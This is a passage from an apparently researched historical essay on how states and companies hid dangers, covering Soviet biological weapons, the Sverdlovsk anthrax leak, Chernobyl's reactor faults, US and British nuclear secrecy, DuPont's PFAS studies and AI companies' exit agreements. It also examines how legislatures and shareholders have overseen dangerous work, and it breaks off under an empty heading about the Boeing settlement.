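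Competition with the United States only partly explains the Soviet biological weapons programme, which began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. American officials may have accidentally encouraged its later expansion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence, and after 1969 a double agent passed on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons work. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that this may have led Soviet officials to increase production of one weapon. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The party papers he had seen never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision,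 so the omission is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

### What the defectors knew

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had thought. Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988, moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999.

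Defectors have reasons to exaggerate, since their welcome depends on the value of what they know. Alibek later worked in American biodefence, an industry that gains when the threat looks large. Biopreparat was also so compartmentalised that even a senior manager saw only part of the work. The history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas provides a check on defectors' accounts. It draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers and declassified American and British files, according to CISSM, the University of Maryland research centre where Leitenberg works.

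The papers confirm the defectors' main claims. By November 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was discussing the programme under the name "Special Problems", including a proposal to destroy the stocks and keep everything else. Leitenberg disagrees with Alibek on some details. Alibek wrote that in 1988 the military wanted biological weapons for its intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. Both accounts could be true if the officers asked for something that nobody built. Alibek is therefore a good witness to the size and organisation of Biopreparat, but a weaker one on weapons that belonged to the Ministry of Defence.

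The same papers show that even the party leader did not fully control the programme. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew that the programme existed and denied it, while his officers habitually lied to him and the Politburo about it. When Western inspectors visited four sites in 1991, they found sterile production tanks and laboratories without equipment.

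### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

The programme's worst known accident happened at a military laboratory that did not belong to Biopreparat. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, an army site in Sverdlovsk, and drifted south over homes and factories. Soviet officials blamed the resulting outbreak on contaminated meat. Articles in Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals repeated this explanation in 1980, and in 1988 two Soviet doctors presented it in the United States, with figures for 96 patients. Several American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the explanation plausible.

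Meselson's team was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk only in 1992 and 1993. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relies on a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, the names on gravestones, and notes on 42 autopsies. The team also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, mainly to learn where each person had been in the first week of April.

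The team could map 66 patients, 60 of whom had worked, lived or attended military classes in a strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19. Five men from other parts of the city helped to date the exposure, because they had attended army reserve classes next to the laboratory that began on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely did so for the rest of the month. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat could not have produced this pattern.

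The false story also did harm. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and that they might have saved more lives had they known. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the leak. By then, at least 21 of the 66 deaths that Meselson's team documented had occurred. Officials then set up checkpoints to seize uninspected meat, though they also gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated most of the district's 59,000 eligible adults.

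In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Sverdlovsk region's party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was to blame for that year's anthrax deaths there. The chairman of his disarmament committee then expressed doubt about the finding. Meselson and colleagues could not learn what work the laboratory had been doing or why the spores escaped. In his memoir, Alibek blames a missing air filter that one shift failed to log, but he did not work there and was repeating what others had told him. A law of April 1992 compensated the families, 13 years after the deaths.

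Secrecy of this kind changes the earlier example in which an agency's officials held back from rushing because they expected to lose 30 and gain only 20. Now suppose they suffer only if the truth comes out, which happens with probability $q$. Their expected loss is then $30q$, and they rush if

$$30q < 20, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

An agency that can hide more than one disaster in three therefore behaves as if its officials had too little to lose, because fear of disgrace restrains them only if outsiders can find out.

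### Known faults in the Chernobyl reactor

The Soviet nuclear industry had a more open purpose, but it kept its accidents secret too. The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The agency published it with a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

Planners compared three kinds of reactor for Chernobyl. The RBMK, a large reactor with a graphite core and water cooling, had the worst engineering and economic ratings. Two ministries approved a gas-cooled design in 1968, but in June 1969 they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to obtain.

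One of the reactor's faults concerned the cooling water. Water absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going, so when it boiled into steam the reaction could speed up and boil more water. Engineers measure such a change in units of β, and a sudden gain of one β makes the power multiply faster than any machinery can respond. The designers believed that losing all the water would by itself shut the reactor down, but calculations in 1980 gave a gain of about five β.

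The emergency shutdown system, which drove neutron-absorbing rods into the core, had a different fault. The rods took 18 seconds to go in, and most had a length of graphite below the absorber. As a fully withdrawn rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. A rule required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to stay in the core. With the equivalent of only seven, pressing the emergency button would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

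Soviet engineers had years of warning about the RBMK reactor's flaws before the Chernobyl accident. In 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad damaged its fuel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but in 1976 a ministry commission and the reactor's scientific managers recommended work on a faster shutdown system, which nobody built. Engineers found the control rod fault in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth unit at Chernobyl. The chief designer wrote to the other plants that he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the matter then lapsed. Less than six weeks after the 1986 accident, the authorities announced a list of technical fixes. A shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds followed, so the earlier delay was not due to the lack of a solution.

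The operators did not know most of this. Nobody had told them the real cause of the Leningrad accident, and they thought the 15-rod rule was only a means of keeping the power evenly spread. Chernobyl had also had its own accident in 1982, when a fuel failure released radioactivity. Rappler (2021), reporting on files that Ukraine had opened, quotes a KGB report on steps "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". The KGB also kept memos on the station's construction and early operation, some of which are in the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019). The state therefore held much of the information that could have prevented the disaster.

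### Output targets and the night of the test

The station was under pressure to produce even though the state owned it. Shteynberg's commission found that bonuses and penalties at most Soviet nuclear plants pushed staff to put planned output ahead of safety when the two conflicted. The designers had made similar choices. They wanted more energy from each load of fuel, which worsened the steam problem. They also designed the emergency system to lower the power in steps where possible, because a sudden shutdown would disturb the electricity grid. American merchant owners face a similar temptation, but a regulator can close their plants.

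The Soviet nuclear safety regulator was weak, and until 1984 it belonged to the ministry that had developed the RBMK reactor. Chernobyl's fourth unit broke at least nine articles of the safety rules in force when it was designed, and the designers never submitted the list of exceptions that those rules required. The unit entered service in December 1983, at the end of a planning year, without a successful trial of one of its safety features. This feature was supposed to use the slowing turbine to run the cooling pumps for a short time if the station lost outside power. Engineers had tried this on another unit in 1982 without success, and they tried again in 1984 and 1985.

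The accident happened during the next attempt, on the night of 25–26 April 1986. The reactor first ran at half power for about eleven hours longer than planned because the Kyiv grid controller needed electricity, and its emergency cooling was switched off throughout. Its thermal power then accidentally fell to 30 megawatts, though the test called for 700. Operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, and went ahead with the test. They probably did not know how few rods were left in the core, because the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk and took at least ten minutes. Soon after 1:23 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for unknown reasons. The falling rods probably set off the surge that destroyed the reactor, though the IAEA's advisers accept that the loss of coolant flow may have started it.

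The Chernobyl test was meant to improve safety, and the staff had little to gain from finishing it except meeting a goal. Shteynberg's commission attributed their persistence to a long-standing habit of reaching any goal no matter what. This fits the theoretical prediction that an agency will cut corners to meet a deadline even when it makes no profit, although in this case it is hard to separate the wish to save time from the need to supply electricity.

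### How the blame moved

In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's advisers accepted this, and the Soviet experts helped them write the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). But according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, the head of the Soviet government's investigation had already told the Politburo on 3 July that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design, and had called for a halt to building them.

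The 1992 report withdrew or revised much of the case against the staff.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The staff broke a ban on running below 700 megawatts | No such ban existed |
| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
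| They left too few rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than anyone had told them |

The advisers still condemned the operators for rewriting the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state that nobody had planned for. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, thought the advisers had not gone far enough in clearing the staff. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) rejected their suggestion that the high flow of cooling water had made the reactor unstable. Soviet courts had sentenced him, the plant's director and its chief engineer to ten years in prison but never tried the reactor's designers, so he had an obvious interest in the question. Still, Shteynberg's commission had also concluded that the extra pumps did not cause the runaway.

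Officials also concealed the number of people affected. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from secret Politburo minutes that hospitals had admitted thousands of people, including many hundreds of children, while the public figures were 32 dead and 209 with radiation sickness. Doctors admitted many people for observation, so the minutes are better evidence of concealment than of the death toll. The Soviet state dissolved five years after the accident and left much of the cost to Ukraine and Belarus, whose people had no part in choosing the reactor.

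### One-party rule as the cause

State money may have had little to do with any of this. A party that controls the courts and the press can hide accidents no matter who pays for the work, and a democracy might expose the same mistakes in state-funded work. Accidents elsewhere provide a rough test.

| Accident | Who paid for the work | Political system | Time until the owner or government admitted it |
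|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's Green Run, 1949 | State | Democracy | 36 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | State | One party | 13 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | State | One party | Two days; more than a year for the rod fault |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utility | Democracy | Same day |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Private utility | Democracy | Same day; about two months for the meltdowns |

The American government hid the Green Run for nearly three times as long as the Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths, and Britain withheld the full inquiry into its 1957 Windscale reactor fire, so long secrecy does not require one-party rule. The cases with the longest delays were military, and the purpose of the work may explain those delays better than the source of the money. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident quickly, but Swedish monitors had already detected the fallout,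 so the quick admission is not evidence of Soviet openness.

Private operators in democracies have also ignored warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation much as the staff at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach them in time. Fukushima's owner calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise far above the plant's defences, but did not strengthen them. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, as the Soviet one had been, and until 1975 a single American agency did both jobs. All these systems neglected known faults, so neither state money nor one-party rule can be the main cause.

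The systems differ more in how they responded to accidents. After Three Mile Island, regulators and companies made far-reaching changes, according to the IAEA, and one of the operators published an account of his own mistakes without facing prosecution. After the Leningrad accident, Soviet officials made few changes and gave other plants a false explanation. At Sverdlovsk, the secret police seized medical records and the government defended an invented cause for more than a decade, whereas Union Carbide could not keep the cause of the Bhopal leak from courts and reporters. One-party rule seems to explain this difference well, because it removed the journalists, judges and legislators who could have forced officials to disclose the truth.

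Private ownership alone does not supply those outsiders. In August 2015, a private company's chemical warehouse exploded in the Chinese port of Tianjin, killing about 170 people. The owners had hidden their stakes behind other people's names and used personal connections to get permits. Chinese courts jailed dozens of company staff and officials, which is more than the Soviet Union did over Sverdlovsk, but the government censored reporting of the disaster and decided how much the public could learn.

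Russia is the closest thing to an experiment, because the Communist Party lost power in 1991 while the state kept paying for the weapons laboratories. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their posts. The American and British governments said in September 1992 that the work was still going on. Russia then agreed to let foreigners into the military sites, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. The former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites opened after American and European governments paid to convert them to civilian work in return for access.

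## What declassified and court-released files show about state and corporate secrecy

The Soviet secrets came out largely because the Soviet Union collapsed. American and British officials and companies keep secrets under laws that also provide ways to end that secrecy. Researchers can now read files that governments and companies once withheld, and can often tell why they withheld them.

### Classification and trade-secret law

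Executive orders govern most American classification, and under them an authorised official decides to classify particular information. Nuclear information has its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls when it passed the first version in 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category the Act defines covers all information on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and using those materials to generate energy.

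A nuclear weapons calculation is Restricted Data from the moment someone makes it, even if no official has classified it. It stays secret until the government decides that it can be published "without undue risk", the test in the U.S. Code. The government applies this rule even to people who have never worked for it. In 1979 it won a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used only public sources and interviews. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret.

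No official has to designate a company's information a trade secret either. Information qualifies if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it.

| | Restricted Data | Other classified information | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nuclear weapons, their materials and nuclear energy | Information whose release officials expect to harm national security | Any information with commercial value as a secret |
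| Who decides | Congress, through the definition | Authorised officials | The owner, unless someone disputes it in court |
| Duration | No limit | 25 years as a rule, with exceptions | As long as the secret holds |
| Longest prison term | Life, for intent to harm the country or help a foreign one | Usually 10 years, but life or death for spying | 10 years, or 15 for helping a foreign government |
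| Ways in for outsiders | Declassification | Declassification, information requests | Lawsuits, regulators, whistleblowers |

Talking to the press is legally riskier for an official than for a company employee. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter makes ordinary theft of a trade secret a crime only if the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An engineer who tells a newspaper about a leaking tank enriches nobody, so prosecutors would struggle to convict her, though her employer could still sue. A civil servant who gives a newspaper a classified report on the same tank can go to prison whatever the motive.

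The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue over trade secrets in federal court, but it also protects whistleblowers. Nobody is liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, but the only penalty for leaving it out is that they can't recover extra damages or legal fees when they sue that employee. According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a court first granted the immunity in March 2018, to a dismissed manager who had passed company secrets to her own lawyer. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

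Courts can force companies to hand over files more easily than they can force the state. A judge can seal a trade secret from the public and still let the victims' lawyers use it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), by contrast, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died on a bomber carrying secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, the families found that it described poor maintenance.

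### Government files on plutonium and Windscale

In 1945 doctors working for the Manhattan Project began injecting hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb programme on 1 January 1947, it inherited a report on two of the patients. A Manhattan Project officer had just recommended releasing it because it revealed nothing beyond what the rules allowed. *The AEC's Reaction*, part of the 1995 report by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how a declassification officer refused in February, warning that the experimenters and the government were open to a "devastating lawsuit". The Commission put the plutonium report back under restriction in March.

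In April, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission made this general policy. He wrote that staff should classify as secret, and not release, any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

New ethical rules then gave the Commission another reason for secrecy. In two 1947 letters, its general manager required written evidence of patients' consent and some hope that the experiment would help them. None of the seventeen plutonium injections given before the letters had met either condition. The Commission would declassify only experiments that met the rules, so it kept the least defensible ones secret. A 1950 report on the injections, whose data became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, stayed closed to the public until 1971.

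The Albuquerque Tribune investigated the injections in 1993, while the Energy Secretary was already reviewing old nuclear secrets. Haywood's memo became public the next year, 47 years after he wrote it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded in *National Security and Governmental Prestige* that officials had publicly limited secrecy to national security while privately citing lawsuits and public relations as reasons for it. Presidential orders have restricted classification to national security since 1951, but officials sometimes asked people to keep unclassified research from the press. The committee also accepted that many cases merited some secrecy, and found that since about 1950 the government had rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects.

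AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the panel's view that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed. This is more a judgement than a finding, because illness and lost trust can't be measured on the same scale. Because records were poor, the panel also could not reassure many of the people exposed.

Britain's secrecy about Windscale, which made plutonium for bombs, protected a diplomatic aim. A reactor there caught fire on 10 October 1957. The government could not hide the fire, because it had to ban milk from an area of 500 square kilometres, but it could hide the causes. Sir William Penney's inquiry finished on 26 October (*Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, reprinted 2017). On 8 November the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible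 information", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates, but he published a "less technical version" of Penney's report.

Macmillan had told his Cabinet that publishing Penney's original report would not be in the public interest. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reported in 1988, when the papers came out, that he had ordered a rewrite and officials had tried to recover every copy. He was then negotiating to restore nuclear co-operation with the United States. In Davies (2017), *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, radiation expert Richard Wakeford explains that Macmillan feared the failings Penney had identified could wreck the talks. Yet an American atomic energy team received information from the original inquiry at the time. Perhaps Macmillan worried less about American experts than about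 Congress, which had to change the law before the two countries could share more weapons information.

When a member of Parliament asked for independent scientists to investigate any future accident, Macmillan replied that nearly all the real experts worked, in one way or another, for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. A state that employs nearly all the experts in a field can keep a secret without threatening anyone, because few outsiders know enough to ask the right question. Even published facts can be overlooked. Hansard (1983) records a minister saying that the fire's release of polonium, a highly radioactive element, had been public knowledge since 1958. The national radiation board was only then examining how this affected its recent estimate of the health effects.

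### Secret patents in the Second World War

States also impose secrecy on inventors they have not paid. In the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, in fields from radar to synthetic materials. The inventors could not disclose or patent their inventions until the government rescinded the orders, nearly all at once, when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this abrupt change to estimate the harm the secrecy did.

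Firms that received patent secrecy orders during World War II moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also restricted commercial use and held back inventions that would have built on the secret ones. But they did keep the technology out of public view, as intended, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*. Demand for military inventions also fell in 1945, so the effect of the orders is hard to isolate.

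Celera's restrictions on its gene data also held back later research. Both cases suggest that secrecy can slow a field for years after the secrecy ends. A company chooses its own secrets, presumably because it expects to gain from them, but a secrecy order can leave an inventor with nothing to sell.

### DuPont and 3M's studies of PFAS

PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in non-stick pans, fabric treatments and firefighting foam. DuPont and 3M made most of the PFAS produced in the United States. For *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff read 39 documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing DuPont and that are now in a University of California archive.

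In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses and advised handling them with "extreme care". By 1970 company staff were describing C8, a PFAS used in making Teflon, as "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 two dogs died two days after a single dose. When tests showed raised liver enzymes in an unusually large share of exposed workers, DuPont sent samples to two laboratories and used the standard that counted more results as normal.

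DuPont also asked about the pregnancies of exposed workers. Among eight, two babies had birth defects affecting their eyes, which 3M had also seen affected in rats. DuPont moved women out of exposed jobs, but in 1981 it told its employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company. Eight pregnancies could not prove that the chemical was responsible, but they were enough for DuPont to change its practice, and it withheld from the women the information behind that decision.

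American law already required companies to report substantial chemical risks to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency took action against DuPont in 2004, using evidence from the lawsuits, and settled for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.2 million in environmental projects. The total was about 1.6% of one year's revenue from C8. More than 3,500 people later received $670.7 million for personal injuries, about 40 times that total.

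Gaber and colleagues say in one passage that the public learned of the danger after a delay of forty years, and in another that the delay was at least 21 years. The longer figure runs to 2011, when a scientific panel that DuPont had to fund under a settlement began linking C8 to human disease. Outside scientists had some warning before then. In 1980 3M's medical director published evidence that fluorochemicals were accumulating in workers' blood, and animal studies reported liver damage during that decade. The 39 documents are a small set supplied by the plaintiffs' lawyer, so they are good evidence of what the companies knew but not of how they usually behaved.

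### How long the secrets lasted

| Secret | Holder | Years of secrecy | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haywood's memo, 1947 | US government | 47 | A newspaper and an official review |
| Penney's report, 1957 | British government | 30 | A rule on releasing old papers |
| DuPont's finding on C8, 1970 | Investor-owned company | About 31 | A landowner's lawsuit |

The DuPont figure runs to 2001, when the company settled its first PFAS suit. DuPont's secret lasted about as long as Macmillan's, so investor ownership did not bring the truth out sooner. The lawsuit exposed it, and took three years from filing to settlement. Once people with a visible injury can sue, a company's secrets are likely to come out faster than a state's, because the company has no immunity and cannot plead national security. The contrast between Bhopal and Sverdlovsk fits this pattern.

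Slow poisons remove much of that advantage, because people who do not know they have been harmed do not sue. In such cases the state may be more predictable than a company, because its archives open on a schedule, though Restricted Data is exempt from any deadline. A company never has to publish its old files, and one DuPont document includes a wish that staff destroy the document itself. All three secrets eventually came out, and the comparison leaves out anything a state or company has successfully hidden.

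### Redactions and exit agreements at AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers redact trade secrets and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. In both states the developer decides what to remove before publication, much as the Commission's declassification officer in 1947 had to judge whether a document could harm the country or only his employer.

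Companies can use contracts to keep secret what trade-secret law does not cover. In May 2024 a journalist revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign although his stake made up most of his family's wealth. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take anyone's stake and released most former employees from the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to their equity and was embarrassed by it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the federal securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage staff from reporting to the authorities, which the company denied.

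The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would have been little use to a worried researcher, because few laws then covered the dangers of advanced AI and there might have been no violation to report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, even if the company has broken no other law. It does not protect them if they go to the press.

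AI companies' secrets will probably come out sooner than DuPont's did. Their staff change employers often, many of them talk publicly about risk, and publicly traded companies must disclose material risks to investors. But everyone who had left OpenAI knew its exit terms, while a worrying test result may be known only to a few current employees. If they stay silent, victims would have to find the result in the company's files. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for only five years, and DuPont's 1970 finding took about 30 years to reach a court.

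## The record of legislatures and shareholders as overseers

Legislators and shareholders supply the money for dangerous work, so they can look into it before anyone gets hurt. Legislators vote on what a state programme may spend, and shareholders elect the directors who run a company. Their record as overseers has depended on what they could find out and what they wanted.

### Hiding the bomb from Congress

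At first the Manhattan Project had no appropriation of its own. Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) explains that the War Department paid for it from money Congress had voted to the Army Corps of Engineers and from a general fund called "Expediting Production". In 1944 officials decided they needed more and asked congressional leaders for $800 million. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson recounts that they also asked the leaders to hide the sum and discourage debate. Seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew. One senator got a phone call about the secret meeting an hour beforehand and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. The money went into the army's spending bill as "Expediting Production", and Edmondson found no challenge to it in the floor debates.

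While leading an investigation of waste in war contracts, Senator Harry Truman came across the Hanford plutonium plant at Pasco, Washington, and asked its managers to testify. On 17 June 1943 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, phoned Truman and politely asked him to stop, according to History.com's *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009). Truman dropped his inquiry into the plant. Less than two years later he became President, and Stimson told him what the plant was for.

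Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was harder to put off. He paid for his own trips to inspect army sites and grew suspicious when the army would not let him into Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, talked him out of a visit in 1944. In February 1945 Patterson told another House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but he refused to answer several questions, and the members did not object. Engel then threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him rough costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being". Engel got his tour after Truman became President.

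The secrecy had a wartime justification, and elected leaders had agreed to it. Better access would probably not have made the work safer. Engel wanted to know whether the army was wasting money, and he would not have learned from a breakdown of housing costs that physicists at Los Alamos were bringing pieces of plutonium together by hand.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress created an overseer that officials found much harder to turn away. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, had nine senators and nine representatives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It had about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to ten. From 1951 officials had to submit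 certain decisions to it in advance, which gave it a chance to block them.

The joint committee knew far more than the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were, and found out only after joining the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee also sent the same bill to both chambers, so other legislators usually had one version to accept or reject, and they seldom changed it.

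The committee used this position mainly to make the programme bigger and faster. In the standard study of the committee, published in 1961, the law scholar Harold Green and the political scientist Allen Rosenthal concluded that its essence was a "positive sense of mission". From late 1949 the committee pressed a cautious Commission to expand. It disregarded the President's budget ceilings, and from 1957 it used its annual bills to start projects that he opposed. Members also tried to get their own states a fair share of the contracts. Green and Rosenthal thought that under ordinary committees the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology.

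The committee did sometimes act on safety. In 1956 the Commission let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers doubted that the site was suitable, and it kept their report from the public. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee, and several colleagues protested. Anderson was also feuding with the Commission's chairman over access to information, so his protest may not show concern about reactors. In 1957 Congress required the advisers to publish such reports. The same law, the Price-Anderson Act, which Anderson had sponsored with another committee member, also capped the industry's liability. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without injuring anyone nearby.

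By the 1970s critics objected that the Commission was both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974. The committee faced much the same complaint. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it in August 1977.

### A weapon that Congress refused to fund

The Appropriations Committees were the only other committees with much say over atomic spending, and House appropriators often clashed with the joint committee. Nearly thirty years after the joint committee was abolished, House appropriators stopped the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a proposed nuclear bomb that would destroy buried bunkers by burrowing into the ground before exploding. George W. Bush's administration asked for $27.6 million to continue studying it in the 2005 fiscal year and expected to spend about $485 million over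 five years.

David Hobson, the Ohio Republican whose subcommittee handled the Energy Department's budget, removed all the money for the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a proposed weapon for destroying buried targets, although his own party held the White House and both chambers. Congress accepted the cut in late 2004. The administration asked for a smaller sum the next year and dropped the request in October 2005. Expert advisers to the government estimated in 2005 that such a weapon could kill from thousands to more than a million people if it exploded in or near a city, depending mostly on its explosive power.

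Hobson had several advantages that Engel lacked. The request was public and had its own line in the budget, and the weapon was still a study, with no factories and few jobs to protect. He could stop it by leaving out the funding, while its supporters needed a majority to restore it. The case shows that Congress can halt a dangerous project early, but it is weaker evidence about a project like the atomic bomb, which employed 120,000 people by early 1945.

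### Directors' duty to monitor safety

Shareholders do not vote on a company's projects, but they can sue directors who neglect their duties. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the main rules for these suits. In the 1996 case *Caremark*, a Delaware judge said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention. They breach this duty if they set up no system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and few succeed.

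*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more specific about safety. Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream company, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it had sold and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular food-safety reports, and that its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019).

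The directors replied that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits and met government rules, so the shareholder was really complaining that a system had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains the court's reasoning that a company can comply with regulations while its board has no way of learning about danger. An ice cream company depends on safe food, so its directors had to make sure news of contamination reached them.

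Shareholders used the same argument against Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Pension funds in New York and Colorado obtained more than 600,000 pages of company records under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect them. The records showed that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The funds then sued the directors, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claims proceed.

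### Who received the Boeing settlement

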